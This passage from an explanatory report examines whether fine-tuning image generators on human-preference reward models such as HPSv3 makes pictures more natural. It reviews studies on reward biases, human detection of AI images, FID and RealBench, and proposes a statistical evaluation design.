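| A blurred, grainy snapshot of two dogs on a beach | Both dogs, sharp and clean | 5 | 9 | 14 |

For the first prompt, the sunset raises the score by more than the missing dog lowers it, so tuning would make pictures like the second one more common. Match would have to count more than 1.33 times as much as looks to reverse the order. For the second prompt, it would have to count more than 1.75 times as much, because the user has asked for something that lowers the mark for looks. No single weight is right for every request. The standard for good looks has to depend on the prompt, and a reward model can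 learn that only if its training data contain enough prompts where people wanted something unpolished.

### When the prompt asks for blur and grain

Blur, grain and uneven light are often what make a picture look like a snapshot. To find out how reward models treat requests for such traits, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, took 300 COCO captions and had an AI model rewrite them to ask for conventionally bad qualities, such as poor lighting or missing detail. Ten generators each made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten version. A large vision-language model then decided which picture followed the rewritten prompt better. Its verdicts agreed well with people's, with a kappa of 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The reward models had to make the same choice:

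| Score | Chose the picture that followed the prompt better |
|---|---|
| BLIP-L | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

HPSv3 preferred the picture the prompt asked for less than half the time. When one prompt asked for a noisy, badly lit picture without background detail, HPSv3 gave the requested picture 0.17 and the clean one 11.56. BLIP and CLIP, which were not trained on human preferences, did best, so the prompts were not too complicated for networks of that kind. All the preference scores built on BLIP and CLIP did worse, which suggests that the preference training was the cause.

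The percentages alone can mislead, because the other statistics that Guo and colleagues report imply that the requested picture was the right answer in at least nine out of ten pairs. A score that favoured bad pictures would therefore also have done well. But the area under the ROC curve, which allows for this imbalance, is still 0.89 for BLIP-L and 0.39 for HPSv3, where guessing would give 0.5.

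Some of the prompts asked for warped objects or surreal scenes, which are hardly natural. A second test used real photographs. The researchers searched AVA, a collection from photography websites, for pictures with deliberate blur, grain, odd exposure and similar traits, and kept 2,928 of them. An AI model wrote two captions for each photograph, one that included its style and one that described only its content. The generator Z-Image Turbo made a clean picture from the second caption. HPSv3 then scored the photograph and the clean picture against the first caption.

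The generated pictures scored 5.90 points higher on average than the real photographs, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15, although they came from a caption that left out the style. The gap was 13.2 points for photographs that looked like degraded analogue film, and about 8 for deliberate blur and for extreme exposure. So a real photograph that matches its prompt can score lower than a generated picture that doesn't. HPSv3's training data also included real photographs, but they were chosen for their beauty. The size of the gap may be different for ordinary pictures, because the photographs in the test were deliberate artistic work that AI models selected and captioned.

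Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern with facial expressions. They generated happy faces and edited them to look angry, frightened or sad. When the prompt asked for the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the edited face higher in only 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so in 96%, 79% and 95%. An image of a woman looking miserable in the rain at a bus stop would be at a disadvantage even if the user had asked for that expression, much as optimisation made faces attractive when the prompt said "unattractive".

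The bias also appeared in DanceFlux, a generator made by tuning FLUX.1-dev with DanceGRPO on HPS-v2.1 and CLIP. Its picture from the rewritten prompt matched that prompt better than its ordinary picture did only about 36% of the time, significantly less often than for the untuned model. CLIP recognised the right pictures well, but adding it to the reward was not enough to prevent this. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on PickScore showed no significant drop compared with its base model (p = 0.57), so preference tuning doesn't always have this effect.

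Guo and colleagues think the reward models work as their developers intended, which is to find pictures that people in general like, and that the mistake is applying that standard to everyone. They argue that even if pleasing the majority is a practical default, it should give way when the user explicitly asks for something else. They also point out that HPSv3's raters had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time to qualify, and that its developers discarded pairs on which raters disagreed, which is where unconventional tastes would show up.

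The study can't show whether this is a technical failure, because people judged which picture followed the prompt, not which one they would choose. HPSv3 would be predicting raters' choices correctly if they read a request for a grainy snapshot and still chose the clean picture. If they chose the grainy one, its predictions would be wrong for a kind of prompt that may have been rare in its training data.

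### Detail that the prompt leaves out

The prompt "a woman waiting at a bus stop" doesn't mention puddles, a torn poster or a stranger's elbow, but a photograph would contain many details like these. Ba and colleagues tested whether scores penalise such extra detail. PickScore and HPSv2 usually ranked the more detailed image higher, but that image came from a newer generator, so it may have scored higher for other reasons.

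In another test, Ba and colleagues kept each generator the same and changed the prompts. They had language models expand 800 short prompts, then made pictures from both versions with six generators. For every generator, the expanded prompts led to lower average scores on CLIP, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore. The ImageReward average fell from 0.19 to −0.08 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 0.96 to 0.91 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. The PickScore average for 3.5 Turbo fell from 22.03 to 22.01, a tiny drop next to the 1.6 points that Flow-GRPO gained by tuning on PickScore.

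Some of the lower scores may be due to missing content rather than extra detail. A generator given a long prompt may leave out something that was in the short one, and a weak generator is more likely to do so, which could explain the large drop for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Experts checked 1,000 samples from the team's training set and found that 95% of the images met the requirements, but those images came from a much stronger generator.

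Ba and colleagues propose two separate scores. The first, called ICT, measures how much of the text's information the picture contains:

$$\text{ICT}(v,t) = \frac{I(v;t)}{I(t)}$$

The first score is 1 once the picture shows everything in the prompt, however much else it contains. The second score, HP, depends only on the picture, not the prompt. The reward is the product of the two scores, so a picture that scores close to zero on either gets a reward close to zero.

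To train these scores, the team took pairs of images that users had ranked, added a third, richer image to each pair, and labelled it as the best. The combined score picked the richer image every time, but this shows only that it had learned the assigned order. On the pairs that users had ranked, it matched their rankings 66.4% of the time, while PickScore matched them 74.8% of the time. The combined score did better as a reward for tuning an image model. Ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts and preferred the tuned model to its base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, 67.3% of the time, and to a version tuned on PickScore 71.4% of the time.

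The annotators judged prompt match and visual appeal, and the extra detail isn't necessarily the kind a photograph has. One of the expanded prompts ends with a request for "Cinematic post-processing" and 8K resolution, so HP may have learned to reward the look of film stills rather than puddles and torn posters. Since HP doesn't receive the prompt, it also can't score blur differently when the user requested it. In the dog example, multiplying the marks gives 18 for the grainy snapshot and 45 for the clean picture, an even larger gap than adding them.

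### Written rules in place of one learned number

*AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) shows a case where 500 steps of tuning on HPSv3 led Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to depart from the prompt. The prompt asked for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. The model added a person, and the image still scored highly.

One picture can't show how common this is, and the benchmark results are mixed. UniGenBench++ and TIIF both measure how well pictures follow instructions:

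| Benchmark | Base model | Tuned on HPSv3 | Tuned on written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniGenBench++, short prompts | 61.0 | 58.8 | 62.7 |
| UniGenBench++, long prompts | 64.0 | 62.6 | 66.9 |
| TIIF, short prompts | 65.3 | 68.8 | 71.6 |
| TIIF, long prompts | 62.7 | 64.3 | 67.9 |

HPSv3 made images match their prompts less well on UniGenBench++ but better on TIIF. On UniGenBench++'s short prompts, for example, the score for following a requested style fell from 87.6 to 81.2. On TIIF's short prompts, style improved, and the largest gain was in rendering text.

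The last column uses AutoRubric-T2I's own method. A vision-language model looks at 256 preference pairs, explains why the winner won, and turns the explanations into general rules. A statistical procedure then keeps the 20 rules that best predict people's choices and gives each a weight $w_j$. To score a picture, a smaller model answers whether it satisfies each rule, and the reward is

$$r = \sum_{j=1}^{20} w_j\,P(\text{yes on rule } j)$$

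This is still a sum, so a gain on one rule can offset a loss on another. But each probability is capped at 1, so once a picture satisfies a rule about lighting, making the light more dramatic does not raise the score. A developer can also see which rules a picture fails. In one test, 30 annotators compared four pictures for each of 20 prompts: one from this method, one from the base model, one from a model tuned on an ordinary preference score, and one from a model tuned on rules from an earlier method. They chose this method's picture as the best 44.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. The annotators did not judge realism separately.

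Another approach is to give the reward model the criterion along with the prompt. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a benchmark of 3,725 pairs across text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Each pair comes with a written criterion, and the right answer is the one people chose under that criterion. A bus-stop snapshot could then win on realism and lose on beauty. The team's own model chose correctly 73.7% of the time when ties were excluded. When ties were allowed, it scored 65.4%, and the best commercial model tested scored 66.5%. These are averages over nine tasks, so they don't show how well any model judges realism in images.

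### Video adds motion

A score that judges a video one frame at a time can miss a cup passing through a table or a face slowly changing shape, because each frame can still look like a photograph. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later project by several of ImageReward's developers, therefore includes stable movement, the amount of motion, physical plausibility and whether objects keep their shape among its nine aspects of video quality. A fine-tuned vision-language model answers 64 yes-or-no questions about each video, and the score is a weighted sum of the "yes" answers. The model learned from the answers of trained annotators, who were consistent 89.3% of the time. This figure is not corrected for chance agreement, which can be high for yes-or-no questions.

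Motion matters more in longer clips. On clips of up to 2 seconds, the image score PickScore predicted people's preferences with 75.4% accuracy, slightly better than VisionReward's 74.4%. On 6-second clips, VisionReward was 72.1% accurate, while the best image score, HPSv2, was 62.5% accurate.

Even with motion in the score, one aspect can pay for another. Xu and colleagues tuned the video generator CogVideoX-5B with direct preference optimization, first on pairs chosen by total score and then only on pairs in which the winner was at least as good in every aspect:

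| Training pairs | Prompt match | Motion | Physics | Keeping shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.733 | 0.053 | 0.344 | 0.653 | 4.303 |
| Chosen by total score | 1.697 | 0.034 | 0.356 | 0.741 | 4.515 |
| Winner at least as good in every aspect | 1.766 | 0.042 | 0.356 | 0.721 | 4.573 |

Training on pairs chosen by total score raised the total, but prompt match fell slightly and the motion score fell by more than a third. Objects kept their shape better, perhaps because they are less likely to distort when little moves. In more than a quarter of these pairs, the winner was worse than the loser in at least one aspect. Removing such pairs restored prompt match but only part of the motion score. The same rule would discard both pairs of dog pictures, since neither picture in each pair wins on both marks. The training pairs and the marks in the table both came from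 VisionReward, so the marks don't confirm that people would find the videos more natural.

### Editing adds a source image

An edited picture also has to stay faithful to the original. If a user asks for a red car to become blue, a beautiful picture of a blue car on a different street is a failure. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *EditReward*, fine-tuned a vision-language model that reads the source image, the instruction and the edited image together. Annotators had given each edit two marks from 1 to 4, one for following the instruction without making other changes and one for visual quality. The quality mark covers plausible light and shadows, freedom from artifacts, and aesthetic appeal (including naturalness), so it again combines realism with beauty.

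The researchers measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.67 for whether the edit followed the instruction and 0.60 for visual quality, so annotators agreed somewhat less about quality, the score most relevant to naturalness.

EditReward predicts the two marks separately and averages them. On GenAI-Bench's editing pairs, it reached 65.7% accuracy, compared with 59.6% for GPT-5 and 25.9% for random guessing. On the team's own, harder benchmark, it was right on 56.5% of pairs but ordered four edits correctly only 11.5% of the time. Jin and colleagues also found that existing models performed poorly on image editing.

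Separate scores did not remove the familiar biases. Wu and colleagues report that EditReward sometimes rewards brightness and strong colour as if they were quality. It gave one over-saturated edit about 3.8 out of 4, while experts gave it about 2. It gave about 3.5 to another edit that badly distorted the background, despite the explicit rule against unrequested changes.

The team also used EditReward to choose training data for an editing model, Step1X-Edit. GPT-4o judged the results on English instructions, with marks out of 10:

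| Training data | Following the instruction | Visual quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 7.13 | 7.00 | 6.44 |
| All 46,000 examples | 7.35 | 6.89 | 6.78 |
| Best 20,000 by EditReward | 7.85 | 6.93 | 7.09 |

The overall score rose by 0.65, but the score for visual quality, which includes realism, fell slightly. The edits followed instructions better but looked no more real, which the overall score alone would not have shown.

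## What evidence would show that images became more natural?

A developer who tunes a generator on HPSv2 and then reports a higher HPSv2 score has shown only that the optimisation worked, since stronger colours alone could raise that score. Checking a second preference score seems safer, but it shares many of the same biases. Suppose tuning changes average naturalness by $\Delta N$ and gloss by $\Delta G$, both in standard deviations, and two scores weigh gloss slightly differently:

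$$\Delta r_1 = \Delta N + 3\,\Delta G, \qquad \Delta r_2 = \Delta N + 2\,\Delta G$$

If naturalness falls by 0.3 and gloss rises by 0.8, the first score goes up by 2.1 and the second by 1.3. The second score seems to confirm an improvement, although the pictures became less natural. It can still reveal a trick that works on only one network, such as a noise pattern that raises HPSv2 and leaves PickScore unchanged, but not a preference that both networks learned from their raters, such as one for attractive faces.

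### Can viewers pick out the photographs?

The most direct test of perceived realism mixes generated pictures with photographs and asks people to label each one. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed an online Microsoft quiz of this kind. In early August 2024, about 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements and got 62% right.

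Participants recognised 63% of the generated pictures and, going by the published totals, about 59% of the photographs. The researchers describe the participants' overall accuracy as slightly better than flipping a coin, but about two-thirds of the pictures were generated, so someone who answered "AI" every time would have got about 67% right.

Signal detection theory combines these two figures into a measure of how well viewers tell the kinds apart:

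$$d' = z(\text{share of generated pictures called generated}) - z(\text{share of photographs called generated})$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A $d'$ of zero means viewers cannot tell generated pictures from photographs. The Microsoft quiz gives about 0.6. The accuracy rates from Kamali and colleagues, 76% for generated pictures and 74% for photographs, give 1.35.

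Viewers may recognise fewer generated pictures after tuning only because they have become more willing to answer "real". Suppose they recognise 66% of the generated pictures, down from 76%, but also call only 16% of the photographs generated, down from 26%. Then $d'$ is 1.41, and they tell the two apart as well as before. A fair test therefore shows the same viewers pictures from the base model, pictures from the tuned model and photographs, in random order.

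The same caution applies to comparisons over time. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, by Das for the research group Epoch AI, reports that US adults identified about 71% of pictures from early Midjourney models but only 54% of those from models released since 2025. Generators have probably become more convincing, but their size, training data and much else also changed over those years, so the trend doesn't show what preference tuning contributed.

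Viewers also judge pictures by what they expect AI images to look like. In the Microsoft quiz, the three pictures that people judged correctly less than 20% of the time were all photographs. The hardest, which 12.6% of viewers got right, shows US troops in Afghanistan beside a helicopter. Its light and colours look unusual, and a fast shutter makes the rotor blades look frozen. Viewers recognised fewer than half of the faces from generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator, as AI-generated. Roca and colleagues note that these networks learned from amateur-looking photographs, while developers tune most diffusion models for aesthetics. They suspect that people now associate the over-refined studio look with AI. If so, preference tuning could make pictures easier to recognise as AI-generated, although the quiz did not compare tuned models with their base models.

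Some pictures are also harder to judge than others. In the study by Kamali and colleagues, accuracy on individual generated pictures ranged from 32% to 99%. It varied with the complexity of the scene and the time people spent looking, according to Kellogg Insight's account of the research, *Are we any good at spotting AI fakes*. Participants in the Microsoft quiz did best on pictures of people and worst on natural and urban landscapes, so a generator could look more realistic in such a test just because it produced fewer pictures of people. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* reports near-chance accuracy, but its 120 pictures were deliberately difficult and its 165 users judged them in 7.3 seconds on average.

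Training can also help people detect generated images. *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026) describes an Australian National University study that trained people to recognise generated faces, in some cases with near-perfect accuracy. *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that training people to look for the right cues nearly doubled their accuracy. A tuned generator might well fool casual viewers more often but trained viewers no more often than before, so a claim about perceived realism should state who the viewers were.

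### Rating realism and counting faults

People can also compare two generated pictures and say which looks more like a photograph. This is more sensitive to small improvements than asking them to label each picture, because they see the difference directly. But their answers may depend on beauty even if the question doesn't mention it, as the experiment with attractive faces showed.

Parthasarathy and colleagues had the same person rate a pair of pictures on every quality, using a five-level scale with an extra option for "not relevant". Each quality gets its own rating, but a rater who has just called one picture more beautiful may be inclined to find its anatomy better too. Having a different person rate each quality would avoid this. The choice of raters may matter less, since ratings from the team's AI researchers and from college students on part of the data correlated between 0.75 and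 0.88, depending on the quality.

A higher win rate against photographs doesn't always mean more natural images. If viewers can't tell generated pictures from photographs, each should win half the time. A generator that wins 70% has overshot, because its pictures fit people's idea of a photograph better than photographs do. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes earlier work in which people judged some AI faces, especially White ones, to be human more often than actual human faces.

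To measure structural soundness, trained annotators should count every malformed hand, merged object or impossible shadow, preferably without knowing which generator made the picture. Faults should be reported per visible hand or per person as well as per picture, because a generator can lower its count per picture by producing pictures with hands in pockets or blurred backgrounds. Each of those pictures might look natural, but the lower count wouldn't mean that the generator had learned to draw hands.

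In CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* (2026), an AI expert says that obvious flaws such as distorted fingers have largely disappeared. When faults are rare, a study needs many pictures to detect an improvement. For example, it needs about 1,140 pictures from each generator to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the fault rate from 4% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level.

### What FID can miss

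FID compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of a network's features for the real pictures ($r$) and the generated ones ($g$):

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

With a single feature, this is $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature is gloss, and real photographs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A generator that makes every picture too glossy by 0.5 gets a distance of 0.25. A generator with the right mean but half the variety, a standard deviation of 0.5, also gets 0.25, so we can't tell from the distance alone whether the pictures look wrong or vary too little. The distance also depends on the reference photographs. A generator that imitates stock photography would score well against stock photographs and worse against family snapshots.

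The full results of the ImageReward paper's comparison of six generators show how hard FID is to relate to human choices:

| Generator | Wins in human ranking | Human rank | FID on COCO | FID rank | ImageReward rank on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openjourney | 507 | 1 | 20.7 | 5 | 3 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1-base | 463 | 2 | 18.8 | 4 | 2 |
| DALL-E 2 | 390 | 3 | 10.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 362 | 4 | 17.9 | 2 | 4 |
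| Versatile Diffusion | 340 | 5 | 18.4 | 3 | 5 |
| CogView 2 | 74 | 6 | 26.2 | 6 | 6 |

Xu and colleagues treat the rank correlation of 0.09 as a weakness of FID, arguing that FID does not account for human preference and that some generators may have seen COCO pictures during training. But FID measures closeness to a set of photographs, so the correlation would also be low if people often preferred pictures that look less like COCO photographs.

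With only six generators, a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.78 to 0.84. Without CogView 2, which came last on both measures, the correlation drops to −0.60. Three generators have FID values within one point of each other, so small errors could change their order.

Part of the disagreement between preference and FID probably comes from the different sets of prompts. ImageReward's ranking matches the human ranking perfectly on users' prompts, but its ranking on COCO captions has a correlation of 0.77 with the human ranking and 0.54 with the FID ranking. Preference and FID may therefore disagree less when both use the same captions.

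### RealBench and its automatic judges

Ye and colleagues developed RealBench to measure photorealism without human raters. It contains 1,000 captioned photographs, mostly from the web and free photography sites, in seven categories with extra weight on portraits. Each generator produces images from the captions, and these images then go through two kinds of automatic test.

One test uses detectors of synthetic images, which estimate the probability that a picture is real. Forensic-Chat looks for visible signs such as greasy skin and unnatural background blur. OmniAID and Effort look for traces in the image data, such as abnormal noise patterns, that a viewer may not notice. GPT-5 also rates pictures one at a time, with instructions to check the areas where artifacts are common.

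In the other test, GPT-5 sees two pictures for the same caption and has to choose the more realistic one. Each generator goes through at least 3,000 such comparisons with photographs and other generators' pictures. Part of the results, in order of the win rate against photographs, is:

| Generator | Win rate against photographs | HPSv3 | Forensic-Chat | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealGen, rewritten prompts | 50.2% | 11.11 | 80.8 | 38.4 |
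| RealGen | 43.4% | 13.61 | 70.6 | 31.7 |
| Nano-Banana | 42.2% | 12.95 | 46.4 | 11.7 |
| SRPO | 40.7% | 12.43 | 64.1 | 24.7 |
| FLUX-Krea | 37.6% | 12.50 | 57.1 | 18.4 |
| SeedDream 3.0 | 36.4% | 12.02 | 63.5 | 8.9 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 33.7% | 12.48 | 75.6 | 5.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 23.8% | 12.06 | 48.6 | 17.5 |
| Qwen-Image | 18.3% | 8.15 | 57.5 | 17.1 |
| FLUX-Pro | 18.2% | 12.78 | 57.5 | 20.9 |
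| FLUX.1-dev | 12.6% | 13.58 | 40.9 | 14.9 |
| SDXL | 9.2% | 9.87 | 43.4 | 8.4 |
| Echo-4o | 6.3% | 12.27 | 38.9 | 15.7 |
| Bagel | 5.5% | 12.43 | 39.5 | 14.5 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 3.7% | 11.61 | 37.2 | 10.7 |

SRPO and Bagel have the same HPSv3 score, but SRPO's images beat photographs more than seven times as often as Bagel's. FLUX.1-dev has the second-highest HPSv3 score but wins only one in eight comparisons with photographs. Over all 15 rows, the rank correlation between HPSv3 and the win rate is 0.27, with a rough 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.68, so the table is compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. The correlation rises to 0.47 without the version of RealGen that rewrites prompts. The rows also aren't independent, since at least six belong to the FLUX family or build on it.

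The table also gives PickScore and HPSv2.1 for each generator, so it can be used to check whether a second preference score adds useful evidence. The rank correlation with the win rate against photographs, which is based on GPT-5's choices about realism, is 0.26 for PickScore and −0.01 for HPSv2.1. Each pair among PickScore, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 correlates much more strongly, at about 0.65. Shared biases would produce this pattern, although the number of generators is small here too.

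Detector scores are also imperfect evidence of naturalness. Forensic-Chat gives GPT-Image-1 the second-highest score in the table, while Effort gives it the lowest, and the rank correlation between the two detectors is only 0.40. A detector that relies on noise patterns might also accept a six-fingered hand with convincing camera noise, or reject a picture that no viewer would doubt. Once developers train a model against a detector, that detector no longer provides a held-out score for the model. RealGen was trained against Forensic-Chat and OmniAID, so its Effort results are more informative than its results from those two.

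GPT-5's scores for single pictures have a rank correlation of 0.95 with the win rates against photographs. GPT-5 produced both, so any bias it has would affect them equally, and their agreement is not strong confirmation. If it wrongly rates cleanly lit pictures as more realistic, for example, a generator that makes such pictures can gain on both measures.

Parthasarathy and colleagues compared earlier vision-language models' ratings of pictures with people's. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.35 for artifacts, 0.40 for anatomy, and 0.50 for the presence of requested objects. Newer models judge pictures much better, but they may still make different errors on a base model's pictures than on its tuned version's. A study that uses an AI judge should therefore have people judge several hundred of the same pictures from each generator, then check whether the AI's error rate differs between generators.

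### What should the tuned generator be compared with?

Researchers should compare the new model with its base model, using the same prompts, starting noise and image size. If the base model works best with different sampling settings, it should use them. Otherwise, part of the apparent improvement may come from running the base model with poor settings.

The base model should also get a version of each prompt that asks for a candid, ordinary photograph, because tuning may only have changed the generator's default style to one it could already produce on request. Ye and colleagues found that rewriting the prompts made pictures more realistic without any change to the generator. Their rewriting model learned to add details of the scene, imperfections and phrases such as "shot on iPhone". With the tuned RealGen, rewriting raised the win rate against photographs from 43% to 50%, but the HPSv3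 preference score fell from 13.61 to 11.11, so a developer relying on that score could easily have rejected the improvement.

Best-of-N provides another comparison. If the base model makes a convincing picture for a given prompt with probability $p$, the chance of at least one convincing picture among $N$ is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p=0.2$ and eight pictures, this is 83%. If a person picks the most natural of eight pictures from the base model, and it is as natural as a single picture from the tuned model, then tuning has mostly made an existing kind of picture more common. That is still useful to anyone who wants only one picture, but it is different from learning to draw something new.

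*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) measured how many pictures from a base model it takes to match one from the tuned model. The tuned model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after Flow-GRPO training on GenEval, a reward that uses an object detector to check for the requested objects, colours and positions. On 398 new prompts, two automatic judges both passed 41.2% of base pictures and 68.0% of tuned ones. A perfect picker, which finds a correct picture whenever there is one, needed 7.5 base pictures to match one tuned picture.

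If the base model had a 41.2% chance of success on every prompt, just over two pictures would have been enough. The actual number is higher because the base model usually succeeds on some prompts and almost never on others. For prompts that didn't specify a position, a person needed to look through about three base pictures. For prompts that did, such as one object to the left of another, eight base pictures included a correct one only 52% of the time, while a single tuned picture was correct 92% of the time. With up to 128 attempts per prompt, the tuned model solved 20 prompts that the base model didn't. The base model solved half of those 20 when given 1,024 attempts.

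Practical pickers did much worse than a perfect picker. When a vision-language model picked the best of 16 pictures from the base model, 58.8% of the chosen pictures were correct, and giving it 32 pictures raised this only to 60.3%. When PickScore picked from 16, 46.5% were correct. Even with 32 pictures to choose from, no practical picker did as well as taking a single picture from the tuned model.

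The human checks in the same study show how much the judge can matter. People found the picture chosen from 16 by the vision-language model correct for 70.4% of prompts and the tuned model's single picture correct for 75.9%:

| Judge | Lead of one tuned picture over best-of-16 |
|---|---|
| People | 5.5 points |
| Object detector similar to the reward | 10.8 points |
| Vision-language model similar to the picker | −0.5 points |

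The detector passed 90% of the correct tuned pictures and 79% of the correct base ones. The vision-language judge passed 35% of the wrong pictures that the picker chose from 16, compared with 19% of the wrong tuned pictures, probably because the picker had selected pictures whose mistakes such models overlook. A test of naturalness should therefore use a judge that works differently from both the reward model and the picker, or have people check the selected pictures.

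Bhatnagar measured prompt match, and the reward didn't come from human rankings, so the figure of 7.5 isn't evidence about realism after preference tuning. The same method would work for realism if people judged that instead of correctness. The study also found less variety after tuning, which a test with one picture per prompt would miss. By its measure, 32 pictures for one prompt were equivalent to 3.1 clearly different pictures for the tuned model and 4.3 for the base model.

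### How many comparisons are enough?

Suppose people compare one base picture and one tuned picture for each prompt and choose the more realistic. If tuning made no difference, the tuned picture would win half the time. The number of independent comparisons needed to distinguish a true win rate $p$ from 50% is

$$n = \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{0.5\cdot0.5}+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For $p=0.55$, the numerator is about 1.96 and the denominator 0.0025, so $n$ is about 780:

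| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 195 |
| 65% | 85 |

A study with 100 comparisons would usually fail to detect a win rate of 55%. Labelling single pictures takes even more judgements than comparing pairs. A study needs about 1,530 judgements for each generator to detect a rise from 40% to 45% in the share of pictures that viewers take for photographs.

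These figures assume independent judgements. If ten people judge the same pair, they react to the same lucky or unlucky pictures. With $m$ judgements per pair and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, $n$ judgements are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For example, 780 judgements from ten people on each of 78 pairs are worth about 280 if $\rho$ is 0.2. More prompts usually help more than more raters. Even the Microsoft quiz, with its 287,000 judgements, used only about 1,050 different pictures.

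### A compact design

The following design tests perceived realism, structural soundness and distributional match separately. The sample sizes follow from the calculations above.

1. Collect 1,200 ordinary photographs that none of the generators has seen, without selecting them for beauty. Write a caption for each that describes its content.
2. For every caption, make a picture with the tuned model, one with the base model, and one with the base model and a fixed request for a candid photograph. Also make eight base pictures and have a person pick the most natural. Give all pictures and photographs the same size and file format.
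3. Show people the tuned picture beside each of the three alternatives and ask which looks more like an unedited photograph. Use a different person for each comparison of the same caption, and randomise the sides.
4. Ask other people to label single pictures as real or generated, with photographs making up half of what they see. Get two judgements per picture, and calculate $d'$ separately for each way of making pictures.
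5. Have trained annotators count faults without knowing the source, and report the rates per picture and per visible hand.
6. For 50 open prompts such as "a person in an office", make 100 pictures with each model and collect comparable photographs. Compare the spread of ages, framing, light and settings, and use FID as an additional check.

The developer should set the main comparison and the rules for excluding data before generating the test pictures. To support a claim that the pictures look more real, the tuned model should win significantly more than half of its comparisons with the base model, and $d'$ should fall. If the tuned model doesn't also beat the base model when the base model is asked for a candid photograph, a better prompt would have been enough. A lower fault rate would support a claim that the pictures are more structurally sound, even if viewers could identify them as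 generated as easily as before. If the pictures for the open prompts became more similar to one another than the photographs are, the developer could still claim that single pictures look more real, but not that the generator matches real photography more closely.

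## Has fine-tuning on preference scores made images more natural?

Fine-tuning on preference scores has sometimes made images more natural, but the most direct test with human raters found no improvement from the usual methods. When researchers tuned FLUX.1-dev to raise its HPS score, the share of its pictures that trained annotators rated excellent for realism stayed the same or fell. Tests with AI judges have had mixed results. One laboratory reports gains, but it trained its reward models on ratings that covered realism. Most earlier studies asked people which picture they preferred.

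### What the first win rates measured

Xu and colleagues tested ReFL, which traces the ImageReward score back through one late denoising step, on 466 prompts from real users and 90 deliberately difficult ones. They compared it with three other ways of tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the same reward model. Dataset filtering adds the label "Weird image" to pictures with low scores, so the generator learns to tell them apart. Reward weighting gives pictures with high scores more influence on training. RAFT has the generator make new pictures, trains it on those with the highest scores, and repeats. People then ranked the pictures for each prompt. The table shows how often each version beat the base model:

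| Method | Real user prompts | Difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 58.8% | 58.5% |
| Dataset filtering | 55.2% | 51.7% |
| RAFT, one round | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| Reward weighting | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| RAFT, two rounds | 30.9% | 33.0% |
| RAFT, three rounds | 21.0% | 26.2% |

ReFL's 58.8% win rate is well above chance for 466 independent comparisons. But the raters ranked images by overall preference, not realism. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt includes long pointy ears, and only ReFL's image shows them correctly. This makes the image match the prompt better but may not make it more realistic.

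In each round, RAFT fine-tuned the model on pictures with high ImageReward scores, yet after three rounds people preferred the base model's picture about four times out of five. Xu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. They add that RAFT can learn only from generated pictures, and even the best of these may be poor for difficult prompts. The raters followed ImageReward's guidelines, which emphasize correct bodies, so the pictures probably lost fidelity as well as appeal, but a single ranking can't separate the two.

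A year later, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues reported a much higher win rate in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024). They tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward, using a method similar to DDPO and about 1.5 million prompts. People preferred the tuned model's pictures to the base model's 80.3% of the time, but the raters again judged image quality and prompt match, not realism.

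The same study reimplemented the older methods on Stable Diffusion 2. ReFL got the highest ImageReward score on user prompts, 1.29 compared with 0.85 for the new method and 0.17 for the base model, but it came fourth out of five when people judged the images. Zhang and colleagues noticed that its pictures had too much detail and high-frequency noise. Reward weighting, which had lost to the base model in the earlier test, came second. In both studies the researchers' own method finished first, perhaps because each team knew best how to set it up.

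### People grade realism before and after tuning

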